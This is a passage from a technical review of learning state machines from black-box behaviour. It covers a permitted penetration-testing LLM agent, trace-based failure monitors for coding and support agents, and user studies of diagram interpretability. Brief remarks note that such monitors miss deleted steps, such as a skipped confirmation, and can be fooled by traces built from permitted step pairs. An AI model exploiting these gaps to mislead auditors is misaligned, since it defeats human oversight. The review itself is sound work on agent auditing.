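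3. It goes through each run again and assigns every step one action category and one reply category from the final list.

Each run becomes a short sequence of pairs. The reply category is useful because the same command can produce a breakthrough on one machine and achieve nothing on another. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) uses a similar procedure for chatbots, in which a language model gives the same label to differently worded requests for confirmation.

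Using a language model to label the runs saves the work of writing a mapper by hand, but ALERGIA, the algorithm that ATLAS uses to learn the machine, treats every label as correct. If the language model calls the same action "read file" in one run and "inspect file" in another, the machine gets two states where one would do. ATLAS requests a new label when one has the wrong format, but Lopez-Miguel and colleagues don't report how often correctly formatted labels were wrong. The labelling model also receives the whole run at once, so it may call a reply "exploitable" partly because of what happened later in the run.

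*Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) provides some evidence on how far labels can be trusted. Badertdinov and Golubev labelled coding agents' actions with hand-written rules, then had six language models label a sample of 500. At least five of the six models agreed on the main type of action in 94% of cases, and the rules matched this consensus in 82.4% of those. For the type of change made to a file, the rules matched the consensus only 68.8% of the time. Language models therefore seem fairly consistent with one another on broad categories, though they could be making the same mistakes.

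### Twelve machines, twenty runs each

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tried ATLAS on an agent for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. The agent, HackingBuddyGPT, starts with an ordinary user's account on a Linux machine and tries to gain administrator rights. Each of the 12 test machines had a deliberate weakness, and the agent attacked each one 20 times, with at most 20 turns per run. The language model DeepSeek V4 Flash ran the agent and later sorted the steps into categories. ALERGIA then learned one Markov chain for each machine. The states are labelled with pairs of action and reply categories, and some also have a label for success.

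On one machine, a misconfigured permission lets the ordinary user act as the administrator. From a single successful run, a security analyst can easily see how the attack worked, but not whether it always works or which steps were typical. The chain for this machine shows that the agent usually begins by looking up its identity or its permissions. After looking up its identity, it often produces a malformed command, which Lopez-Miguel and colleagues identify as a recurring failure of the language model. All the observed paths still end in success.

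The chain also shows wasted effort. The reply that reveals the misconfigured permission gives the agent all the information it needs, but the agent uses the permission immediately in only 30% of cases. In the other 70%, it explores further first, for instance by checking something the reply has already shown. The probability that it succeeds within two steps of the permission check is 0.4. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues say they don't know why the agent takes the extra steps.

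These percentages are rough because they come from only 20 runs. If each run passed through the state once, 30% would be six runs, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12% to 54%. The delay is clearly common on this machine, but a behavior that appears in only one run out of 50 would probably not show up in 20.

The small number of runs also makes it harder for ALERGIA to detect whether an agent's earlier steps affect its next one. With α at 0.05 and 20 visits to each of two states with the same label, ALERGIA merges them unless one leads to some next step at least 61 percentage points more often than the other. With 1,000 visits to each, a difference of 9 points would be enough to keep them separate. Most of the states in these chains therefore probably exist because their labels differ, rather than because ALERGIA detected an effect of earlier steps.

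### From 57 states to seven

Even 20 short runs can produce a chain that is hard to read. The chains for two machines have 57 and 41 states, largely because the agent explores a lot before it finds anything. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues reduced each chain to seven states, using a different method for each.

The 57-state chain was reduced to the states that lie on some path from the start to success, and its loops were then removed. The resulting chain contains all the shortest successful paths. It shows that the agent always starts by exploring and that the crucial step is reading one particular file. Because the reduced chain omits all unsuccessful behaviour, it can help explain how the agent succeeds but not why it fails.

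A task that needs a lot of exploration can leave too many states even after this reduction. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues therefore simplified the 41-state chain in three steps. They kept only the most probable transitions from each state, then deleted every state that could no longer lead to success. Finally, they merged each group of states in which the agent can get from any state to any other, since such a group usually represents wandering around. Two groups, of 2 and 11 states, became one state each. By this count, the first two steps must have removed 23 states, and merging reduced the remaining 18 to seven.

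Merging states partly hid an important step. Reading a certain file matters for success on this machine, and the reduced diagram shows it as a separate state. But the step also occurs inside one of the merged groups, which otherwise consist mainly of exploration, so a reader could miss that the agent sometimes finds the decisive information there. The method groups states by how they are connected, so it can't distinguish a useful step from a useless one in the same loop. Keeping only probable transitions could also hide important behavior, because an unusual but successful route may be the one an auditor most needs to know about.

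ATLAS is a proof of concept on one kind of task, and its user studies are still only planned.

### One state for each kind of step

Cho and colleagues used far more data and a much simpler rule for merging states. Their 12 public datasets cover coding, web browsing, customer service, and computer and phone use, with 184 to 8,337 traces each. They built a prefix tree and merged all states that the traces reach by the same last symbol.

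Suppose a trace is the sequence user, search, edit, search, execute, where "user" is a user's request and "execute" is running a program. Its prefix tree is a chain of six states.

| History | Last symbol | State after merging |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing yet) | none | start |
| user | user | user |
| user, search | search | search |
| user, search, edit | edit | edit |
| user, search, edit, search | search | search |
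| user, search, edit, search, execute | execute | execute |

The two histories that end in a search are merged into one state, which leaves five states. The transitions from search to edit and from edit back to search now form a loop. The machine still accepts the original trace, but it also accepts "user, search, execute" and traces that alternate between searching and editing any number of times. A final clean-up step deletes transitions that occur only once in the whole dataset, unless a state has no other outgoing transition.

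RPNI, k-tails and ALERGIA compare what can happen after two histories before merging them. The rule used by Cho and colleagues merges histories that end in the same symbol, without checking whether their futures agree. If an agent always executes the program after its second search and never after its first, the merged machine doesn't record this difference. It also can't be used to check a requirement such as "the agent never executes the program before editing it", because the machine would appear to violate the requirement even if no run did.

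The rule also fixes the machine's size in advance, at one state for each symbol plus a start state, so alphabets of 6 to 42 symbols give machines of 7 to 43 states. The small size reflects how the researchers grouped the steps and is not a finding about the agents. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that this is a classical construction, known in business-process analysis as a directly-follows graph. It is fast, taking at most 110 milliseconds per machine in their timings, and it provides plenty of observations for each state.

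They also report that their machines are 15 to 3,036 times smaller than those from RPNI, but this comparison means little. Their version of RPNI kept most of the prefix tree when it had no rejected traces, and they stopped it after two minutes on most datasets. Standard RPNI would have merged everything into a single state, as EDSM did in their experiments. The comparison with ALERGIA is more informative. Its machines followed new traces about equally well and had one to six times as many states.

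### What near-perfect replay is worth

On every dataset, the machines could follow at least 99.7% of an average unseen trace before getting stuck. This is not very surprising, because a trace replays completely if every pair of neighbouring steps has occurred in the training data. With a few dozen symbols and hundreds of runs, nearly all the usual pairs soon appear. For the coding agent SWE-agent, 240 of the 1,600 training traces were enough to reach 99%. The 2,000 traces in that dataset follow 1,730 different sequences but use the same small set of pairs.

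A machine that accepted everything would also have perfect fitness, so Cho and colleagues tested theirs on random sequences of symbols and on real traces with the steps shuffled. The machines rejected all the random sequences and at least 99.9% of the shuffled ones. This shows that they don't accept everything, but the test is easy to pass because one forbidden pair of adjacent steps is enough for a rejection. Even a machine that allowed half of all possible pairs would accept only about one random 30-step sequence in 500 million.

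Small changes to real traces are harder to detect. The machines rejected 90% to 100% of the traces in which Cho and colleagues had inserted a step or swapped two neighbouring steps, but only 61% of those with a single step deleted on a dataset of telecom support calls. A missing step may be the most important change for an auditor, for example if an agent skips a confirmation. Cho and colleagues note that someone could deliberately construct a misleading trace from permitted pairs.

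### Telling failed runs from successful ones

Whether the machine can replay a trace is a very weak predictor of whether the agent succeeded. Cho and colleagues therefore used the machine to organise other information, recording for each state how often the run visited it, how long the messages were and how often errors occurred. They added measures of how improbable the run's transitions were, then trained a classifier on labelled runs to predict failure.

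On new runs from nine datasets, the classifier had an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.94. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run receives a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a small neural network with and without the information organised by state.

| Dataset | Main classifier | Network without the machine | Network with the machine |
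|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom support | 0.941 | 0.962 | 0.969 |
| Web browsing (WebArena) | 0.903 | 0.848 | 0.861 |
| Desktop use (AgentNet) | 0.890 | 0.878 | 0.920 |
| Airline support | 0.864 | 0.816 | 0.839 |
| Coding (SWE-agent) | 0.799 | 0.782 | 0.790 |
| Retail support | 0.779 | 0.747 | 0.800 |
| Coding (SWE-smith) | 0.703 | 0.663 | 0.699 |

The state machine improved results on all seven datasets, but usually not by much. On telecom support, which had the highest score, the network reached 0.962 without the machine, using only step frequencies, run length and a measure of the run's variety. Some of the improvement on the other datasets may come from message lengths and error rates, which the simpler version didn't have and which are not part of the state machine.

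The machine is more useful for seeing how runs fail. Failed SWE-agent runs contain 54.8 returns to earlier states on average, compared with 25.3 in successful runs. Of the failed runs, 44% are long and get stuck in a cycle of editing, while 56% are much shorter and end normally with a wrong solution. In airline support, failed runs have more turns of conversation with the customer (4.2 compared with 2.8). But in WebArena, successful runs loop more than failed ones, probably because finding the right page takes exploration.

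Cho and colleagues also simulated a monitor that stops a SWE-agent run when it loops too much. The monitor caught 95.5% of the failures, on average about a third of the way through the run. Of its alarms, 85.9% were correct. However, 84.3% of all runs failed, so a monitor that stopped every run would have been right almost as often and would have caught every failure. With a much stricter threshold, all alarms were correct, but the monitor caught only 11.3% of the failures.

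### Does the harness matter more than the model?

In the three customer-service datasets, four language models work on the same tasks with the same tools. A single machine built from all four models' runs replays each model's runs perfectly. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that, within these tasks, the harness shapes the structure of behaviour more than the language model does.

The perfect score is weak evidence that the four models behave alike, because the combined machine contains every transition that any of them used, except a few that occurred only once. It would replay each model's runs well even if the models had little in common. A better test is to build the machine from one model's runs and replay another's on it. Average fitness in that test was 0.962 for airline support, 0.972 for retail and 0.990 for telecom, which shows that the models mostly use the same pairs of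 steps.

Some of this overlap is unavoidable because the alphabet includes replies from the tools and the customer, and the harness enforces the order of turns. In the retail dataset, for example, the tool's reply always follows a request for an order's details, whichever model made the request.

Each state depends only on the last step, so the comparison also ignores much of what could distinguish the models. Suppose one coding agent tests its program after nine edits in ten and another after one edit in a hundred. Most programmers would say they work very differently, but they have the same machine because both use the transitions from "edit" to "test" and from "edit" to "edit". The transition frequencies would show the difference, and Cho and colleagues found more variation in them. Failure predictors scored 0.877 on average on the model they had learned from, but 0.786 on the other models.

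The experiment also didn't vary the harness, so it can't show whether the language model or the harness matters more. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) points out that earlier comparisons often used different language models in different harnesses, which makes the two effects impossible to separate.

Badertdinov and Golubev's study of 143,209 coding-agent runs provides a better test. They found 60 pairs of agents that used the same harness with different models and solved the same share of tasks to within one percentage point. They compared each pair on six measures, including the number of actions, the share spent exploring and the number of tests run. Every pair differed clearly on at least two measures, and 96.7% differed on at least three. When they split one agent's runs into two halves, only 0.78% of comparisons between the halves showed that many differences. The choice of model therefore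 affects an agent's behavior even when the harness is the same and the success rates are nearly equal. Similarly, in *Graphectory Viewer*, graphs of runs in a single harness averaged about 15 nodes with DeepSeek-V3 and 46 with Claude Sonnet 4.

The harness also affects which tools an agent uses. Claude Opus 4.7 made 37% of its edits with the built-in editing tool in a general-purpose harness, and 92.4% in Claude Code. Its use of the built-in reading tool rose from 5.5% to 90.5%. A state machine whose symbols are tool names would show two very different agents here, while one with the broad symbols "read" and "edit" might show hardly any difference. What a learned machine shows about an agent therefore depends partly on the choice of symbols.

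How predictable an agent is also depends on how much freedom the harness allows. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) predicted agents' next actions correctly 82% of the time for a harness with a fixed procedure, 73% for one that strongly constrains the model, and 50% for an open-ended agent using Claude 3.5. Together, these results suggest that the harness largely determines which steps can follow one another, while the model strongly influences how often they do.

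### How far back does an agent's behaviour depend on its past?

A machine that represents only the last step is adequate if earlier steps add little to predicting the next step. Cho and colleagues measured this on three datasets with entropy, the measure of uncertainty in bits that MELA uses to choose inputs.

| Steps already known | SWE-agent | SWE-smith | Web browsing (Mind2Web) |
|---|---|---|---|
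| none | 2.16 | 1.98 | 1.69 |
| last step | 1.06 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| last two | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| last three | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.68 |

Knowing the last step removes 51% to 68% of the uncertainty about the next step. For SWE-agent, also knowing the step before it removes a quarter of what remains, and a third step adds almost nothing. The rise from 0.74 to 0.79 for Mind2Web must be an estimation error, since extra information can't increase the true uncertainty. In a separate test on new SWE-agent runs, a predictor with access to the last seven steps needed 0.687 bits per step, compared with 1.071 for the state machine. One step of memory is therefore a good first approximation, but it misses a substantial part of the pattern.

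More memory doesn't help with every task, though. When Cho and colleagues based their measures of improbability on the last two steps, the average AUROC for predicting failure fell by 0.021. Machines from ALERGIA, which can represent a longer history, also predicted failure less well on eight of nine datasets. With more states, there is less data for each one, so the estimates become less reliable.

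Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, make the memory assumption explicit and test it. Their method, TraceToChain, groups similar steps into states such as "plan", "tool call" and "retry", and adds two final states for success and failure. The resulting Markov chain can answer questions that a plain success rate can't, such as how much a larger limit on the number of steps would help. In the simplest case, with one working state, a probability s of succeeding at each step and a probability f of failing, the chance of success within d steps is

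R(d) = s/(s + f) × (1 − (1 − s − f)^d).

If s is 0.2 and f is 0.1, the agent succeeds within five steps 55% of the time and within ten steps 65% of the time. Raising the step limit further never brings the success rate above 67%. The calculation assumes that the probabilities depend only on the current state. If an agent that has already failed at something three times is likely to keep failing, the formula will overstate the value of extra steps.

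TraceToChain therefore compares the chain with a more complicated one, in which the next state depends on the current state and the one before it. The second chain always fits the training data at least as well, so the test penalises it for its extra parameters:

ΔAIC = 2(k₂ − k₁) − 2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁).

Here k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of parameters in the two chains, and ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the logarithms of the probabilities they give to the data. If the result is positive, one step of memory is enough. With five working states, the one-step chain has 30 parameters and the chain with longer memory has 150, so the longer memory has to raise the log-probability by more than 120 to be worth including. TraceToChain accepts a chain only if it passes this test and a second one, which checks whether successful runs take about as many steps as the chain predicts.

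Tran-Truong and Le tried the tests on artificial traces for which they knew the number of steps of memory. Both tests accepted the simple chain for all 30 collections with one step of memory. For the 15 collections with two steps, the memory test rejected the chain every time, but the timing test never did. Evidently, a chain can predict when runs will end even when it gets the order of events wrong.

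They then fitted chains to 200 traces for each of seven kinds of agent and compared the chains' predictions with 200 further traces. For every step limit up to 50, the predicted share of successful runs was within 5.3 percentage points of the actual share. With 200 test traces, chance could easily produce a gap that large, so the test could hardly have shown a better fit.

But these traces came from a simulator, not from agents. Tran-Truong and Le generated them from Markov chains with one step of memory, then added noise to the features of each step and cut some traces short. The experiment shows that TraceToChain can recover such a chain when one exists but, as Tran-Truong and Le say, gives no evidence that real agents behave like one. They leave real traces from coding and customer-service benchmarks to future work, because the method needs consistent data about every step.

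| | ATLAS | Cho and colleagues | TraceToChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a state represents | an action and its reply, plus any earlier history that ALERGIA detects | the last step | a group of similar steps |
| Assumption about memory | earlier steps may matter | the last step is enough | the current state is enough, unless a test rejects this |
| Data | 20 runs for each of 12 machines | 184 to 8,337 recorded traces per dataset | 400 simulated traces for each of seven kinds of agent |
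| Checked on new traces | no such check of the chains reported | replay, next steps and failure | success within a given number of steps, in simulation only |

Only Cho and colleagues tested their machines on new recordings of real behaviour. Those tests support their results on replay, next-step prediction and failure prediction, but not the claim that the harness matters more than the model. The malformed commands and needless steps that ATLAS found come from the 20 runs that ALERGIA used to learn the chain. Another 20 runs on the same machine would be an easy way to check whether these patterns persist.

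New runs of the same agent are also the easiest test for a learned machine. A new model is a harder test, and developers frequently replace the model. Badertdinov and Golubev found that Claude Opus 4.6 used one common command for reading selected lines of a file in 6.9% of its reads, while the next version, 4.7, used it in 58.8% with the same harness. A machine learned from 4.6 with a separate symbol for that command would have been out of date when 4.7 arrived.

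## Can people understand a system from its learned state machine?

State machines have a reputation for being easy to understand. Hammerschmidt and colleagues asked where this reputation comes from and identified four properties:

- A state machine has a simple graphical form, with circles for states and labelled arrows for transitions.
- Its computation is transparent. Every symbol works in the same way, so a reader can follow a sequence by hand and compare its path with other paths.
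- It can generate examples. A reader who isn't sure what the machine describes can produce sample sequences, or use a model checker to find out whether something can ever happen.
- Its theory is well understood, and many engineers already know state machines from designing systems.

Hammerschmidt and colleagues give the example of a machine learned from recordings of drivers following another car. In one loop, the driver is close behind and slower than the car in front, then matches its speed, then goes faster, then matches it again. Drivers will recognise this as keeping a short distance. Hammerschmidt and colleagues also report that looking at the diagram of the Océ printer controller was enough to find deadlocks, which are states where the system gets stuck, and that the diagram helped reveal bugs the developers didn't know about.

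They caution, however, that interpretability depends on what the user needs and is not built into the model or the algorithm. A diagram that shows an engineer where a printer can get stuck may be useless to an operator who wants to know why this morning's job failed. The evidence for the four properties also comes from case studies in which specialists read the machines, not from tests with other readers.

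How well people understand a state machine also depends heavily on its labels. *SoK* (Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, 2022), a review of explainable machine learning in computer security, mentions studies that replace feature names with numbers, which turns an interpretable model into a black box. A state machine with transitions labelled "17" and "42" would still have all four properties, but a reader would learn very little from it.

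### Large machines with short rules

A machine with thousands of states has the same four properties as one with three, but nobody can read it the same way. The machine for the printer controller has 262,570 transitions. In the drawing that Hammerschmidt and colleagues reproduce, each state is a dot. A reader might spot a dead end in such a picture but couldn't follow one print job through it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of current methods for explaining neural networks, refers to research suggesting that people can mentally simulate a model only if it has no more than a handful of interacting parts.

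The number of states can be a poor guide to how complicated a system is, though. Cache replacement policies are a good example. A processor's cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of data from the main memory, and when it is full, the replacement policy determines which copy to discard to make room for new data. These policies affect how fast programs run and how much secret information their timing can reveal, but manufacturers document them poorly.

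*CacheQuery* (Vila, Guarnieri and colleagues, 2019) learned the cache policies of three Intel processors. A cache consists of many small sets of slots, called lines, and the researchers treated one set at a time as a black box. Their tool loaded data and timed each load to tell whether the data was already in the cache (a fast load, or hit) or not (a slow load, or miss). A mapper turned these results into an alphabet suited to the policy. The inputs were "use line 1", "use line 2" and so on, plus a request to free a line, and the output was the line that the policy freed.

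Before working on real chips, the researchers learned state machines for well-known replacement policies from simulated caches. One of these policies can be described in a sentence: it discards the line that has gone unused the longest. But its machine has 24 states for a set of four lines and 720 for a set of six, because each order in which the processor could have last used the lines is a separate state.

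On the two newer processors, the researchers found two previously undocumented policies. New1, in the second-level cache, has 160 states. New2, in part of the third-level cache, has 175 states when each set is reduced to four lines, which the researchers did using an Intel feature. With five inputs, their state diagrams would have 800 and 875 arrows.

Vila and colleagues then converted the machines into rules by program synthesis, in which a solver searches for a short program that behaves exactly like the learned machine. They supplied a template that gives each line a small number called its age, and the solver had to work out how the ages change. It took nearly 10 hours for New1 and 26 hours for New2. These are the rules for New1:

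1. When the processor uses data that is already in a line, that line's age becomes 0.
2. When the cache needs room, it replaces the data in the first line from the left with age 3.
3. The new data starts at age 1.
4. If no line now has age 3, every line except the one just used or replaced grows older by one, and this repeats until some line reaches 3.

A reader can now work out by hand what the cache will do.

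| Event | Line replaced | Ages afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| start | none | 3, 3, 3, 0 |
| miss | first | 1, 3, 3, 0 |
| miss | second | 1, 1, 3, 0 |
| miss | third | 3, 3, 1, 2 |
| hit on the first line | none | 0, 3, 1, 2 |
| miss | second | 1, 1, 2, 3 |

The rules also explain how many states each machine has. Four lines with four possible ages allow 256 combinations. Both policies always leave at least one line at age 3, which excludes 81 of these and leaves 175, the number of states in New2. In New1, the line just used or replaced keeps its age of 0 or 1. This excludes the 15 remaining combinations that contain only 2s and 3s, leaving 160.

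Vila and colleagues emphasise that the rules help in comparing policies. They could see from the rules, but not from the state machines, that both policies are variants of a known one called SRRIP-HP. The main difference is that SRRIP-HP adjusts the ages only before a miss.

This approach works only if the template suits the system. All three processors use a policy called PLRU in their first-level caches. PLRU keeps its records in a tree instead of giving each line an age, so the template can't express it, even though its machine for four lines has only eight states. Vila and colleagues tried a template that allowed for trees, but the solver didn't finish. They could choose a sensible template for the other policies because cache designers already think in terms of ages, but someone studying an unfamiliar system may have no such starting point.

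### What a smaller diagram leaves out

Without a template, the usual way to make a machine readable is to shrink its diagram by merging states. On the turnstile that stores up to two credits, one could merge "one credit" and "two credits" into "some credit". A push from "some credit" then leads either to "no credit" or back to "some credit". The merged diagram therefore contains a path on which a passenger inserts one coin and the arm turns ten times, which the real turnstile doesn't allow. But it still shows correctly that the arm never turns before the first coin. Merging states never removes a path, so anything impossible in the merged diagram is also impossible in the full machine.

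Cutting rare transitions has the opposite effect. If passengers seldom pay twice in a row, the transition from "one credit" to "two credits" is cut first, which also removes the third state. The result is almost identical to the designers' two-state machine, so the reader no longer sees the one unexpected behavior that learning had revealed. Every remaining path exists in the full machine, but a path's absence doesn't show that the full machine lacks it. The reduced models of language-model agents carry the same risk.

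In *Size and Accuracy in Model Inference*, Busany, Maoz and Yulazari look for a better compromise between size and accuracy in k-tails, a method that merges states with the same recorded continuations up to length k. They start with five recordings of a program that manages files on a server. With k = 1, the machine has 21 states and 30 transitions, but it allows the sequence "change directory, list files, make directory", which is in none of the recordings. With k = 2, the machine no longer allows that sequence, but it grows to 31 states and 38 transitions.

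They solve this by letting the user choose a different k for each event. With k = 2 for "list files" and k = 1 for everything else, the machine has 22 states and 30 transitions and no longer accepts the unwanted sequence. They then merge states that have equivalent pasts, which reduces the machine to 19 states and 27 transitions without changing the sequences it accepts. In their wider tests, merging made machines 10% to 40% smaller, so part of a diagram can be redundant. Choosing k is harder, because the user has to know beforehand which events matter, and an unexpected fault may involve other events.

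A reader with a specific question can also remove everything irrelevant to it. *Visually Reasoning about System and Resource Behavior* (Ohmann, Stanley and colleagues) presents Perfume, a tool that learns a state machine from logs and labels each transition with the time or memory it used. In one example, a music player sometimes takes a long time to resume a paused song. A developer uses Perfume to remove all sessions in which the listener never resumed. In the smaller diagram, the slow restarts, which take 4.7 to 8.2 seconds, come after the player has spent only 0.2 to 0.5 seconds saving the song. When listeners press play again very quickly, the player hasn't finished saving the song and has to download it again.

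This diagram answers the developer's question well, but it no longer describes the sessions that ended after a pause, so it would mislead anyone investigating those. Even for the original question, a narrow explanation can be fragile. Poyiadzi and colleagues built surrogates of a neural network to cover regions of different sizes. In the largest region, a higher value of one feature made a certain answer more likely, but in smaller regions it made the same answer less likely. A reader who saw only one of these surrogates could not tell that another showed the opposite effect.

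### What experiments with readers have found

Busany and colleagues assume that smaller machines are easier to understand, and acknowledge that they have not tested this with engineers. Such tests are uncommon in related fields too. Nadeem and colleagues found that researchers evaluated explanations with user studies in only 14% of cases, although most of the reviewed work was meant to help people make decisions.

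Ohmann and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with 40 students from a software engineering course, who had five years of programming experience on average. Each student investigated the music player and a video game that gradually used up memory. For one system they had only the logs, and for the other they also had Perfume. They answered eight questions about each system that led towards the bug.

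| | Logs only | Logs and Perfume |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 84.1% | 91.0% |
| Average time | 1,569 seconds | 1,325 seconds |

The difference in accuracy was just statistically significant (p = 0.049), and the difference in time just missed the usual threshold (p = 0.060). Of the 38 students who gave feedback, 28 found Perfume more useful than the logs.

Perfume helped a little, but it isn't clear how much of the benefit came from the state machine, because the tool also lists rules that hold in every recorded session and highlights the matching log lines when a user clicks on a transition. The students did well with the logs alone, which left little room for improvement. Real logs can be far longer, and a diagram might help more with those. The researchers wrote the logs by hand to contain the bugs, so the experiment tested how well students understood a set of recordings, not whether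 they could predict how a working system would behave.

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports a less favourable result for diagrams. Its 20 participants answered questions about how several artificial agents worked together. They did better with a new kind of summary designed for this purpose than with the baseline, a set of abstract policy graphs, which resemble state machines. Each agent had its own graph, with its most likely sequence of tasks highlighted. The graphs were probably less helpful because readers had to work out for themselves how the agents' actions fit together.

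Participants rated the summaries after learning how accurate their answers had been, yet they showed only a limited preference for the one that had helped them more. The paper suggests that they may have liked the graphs for their resemblance to familiar flowcharts. If so, a state diagram can make people feel that they understand a system better than they do, and asking whether they find the diagram clear is a poor test of their understanding.

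No controlled study appears to have tested whether people can use a state machine learned from a black box to predict what that black box will do. Such a study could adapt a task from *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025). Participants studied a simulated driver that behaved normally until a certain condition on its lane was met, when a second policy took over and drove out of control. They had to identify that condition. The study compared two other kinds of explanation, but a new one could give one group a learned state machine and another the raw traces, then compare how many people in each group identify the condition.

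In their research agenda, Fortz and colleagues treat this question as open. They ask when users benefit from learning an explainable model, and how learning methods can provide explanations that people can follow. They also ask which properties make a model useful, such as completeness, faithfulness or size, and note that nobody has studied this comprehensively. They warn that a learned model may be huge and at the wrong level of abstraction for people. They suggest steering the learning towards a more abstract machine, or deriving something else from the learned model, such as logical formulas. The cache policies support the second suggestion, since New1's four rules are easier to use than a diagram of its 160 states would be.

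### Does the machine explain the system or only itself?

Even a reader who understands a surrogate perfectly may not understand the system, because the surrogate may arrive at the same outputs in a completely different way. Nadeem and colleagues discuss how explanations of black boxes can mislead, and recommend models that are interpretable by design. This is good advice for someone building a system, but it doesn't help someone who has to investigate a sealed chip.

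*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* develops the objection. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to reflect the people's emotions. Similarly, several methods for explaining neural networks produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

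According to the paper, the deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations often fit the same evidence. It treats an explanation e as a surrogate that answers questions q about a system, and defines its error as

L(e) = the average over q of D(the system's answer to q, e's answer to q),

where D measures how far apart two answers are. The evidence singles out one explanation only if a single candidate has the lowest error. Asking fewer kinds of question can't solve the problem, because it can only increase the number of candidates that fit perfectly. Preferring the simplest candidate doesn't always solve it either, since several may be equally simple.

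State machines have an advantage over most other explanations because a system's complete behaviour determines its smallest deterministic machine. But a learner observes only part of that behaviour, so several machines may fit the observations.

Even if the learned machine is unique, more than one set of rules may describe it. Vila and colleagues mention that their solver starts from a random seed, and that a different seed might produce different rules for the same machine. The ages in the rules for New1 are therefore a convenient way to describe the policy, but the chip may not store ages at all.

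The best reply to the objection is that a state machine gives definite predictions that an experimenter can test on the system itself. In the table for New1, the last miss replaces the second line. Without the hit just before it, the miss would have replaced the first line. Anyone with the right processor can run both sequences and check which line is replaced. If the results match the predictions, the reader has learned something about the chip and not just about a diagram. Otherwise, the explanation is wrong. Researchers use the same check when they replay a suspected security violation on the real server.

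Testing also guards against mistakes introduced by shrinking a diagram. For example, a reader of the grouped turnstile diagram who expects ten turns from one coin will see that prediction fail at the second push. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself takes a pragmatic view, treating explanations as useful models for predicting and controlling a system. By that standard, a surrogate that keeps passing new tests is a useful explanation.

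Evidence for the learned cache policies comes from more than one method. Andreas Abel and Jan Reineke independently compared the responses of real processors with about 300 simulated policies, and Vila and colleagues confirmed several of their findings. But Vila and colleagues switched off features such as prefetching, in which the processor loads data before a program requests it. They acknowledge that a policy might use information from these features, in which case the learned machine would be only part of the real one. More tests with the features switched off would not reveal the missing part.

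### Knowing what and knowing why

Successful predictions show that a reader knows what a system will do, but the state machine answers only some questions about why. The rules for New1 explain why the cache discarded a certain piece of data. Its line was the first with age 3, and the data would have survived if the processor had used it a moment earlier. An experimenter can check this by changing the access sequence. The state machine doesn't show why Intel chose this policy or which circuits carry it out.

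The music player falls in between. The diagram shows that slow restarts follow short saves, but not that an unfinished save forces the player to download the song again. The developer can work that out because she knows the player is supposed to store a paused song on the device. Hammerschmidt and colleagues see this use of background knowledge as a major advantage of state machines, because a familiar kind of diagram makes it easy for people to apply what they already know.

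Readers can also easily read too much into a diagram. The loop in the driving model looks like a person keeping a short distance from the car in front, but an automatic system that adjusted speed the same way would produce the same loop. Even if the machine matched the recordings perfectly, a reader couldn't tell from it whether a person or an automatic system was driving.
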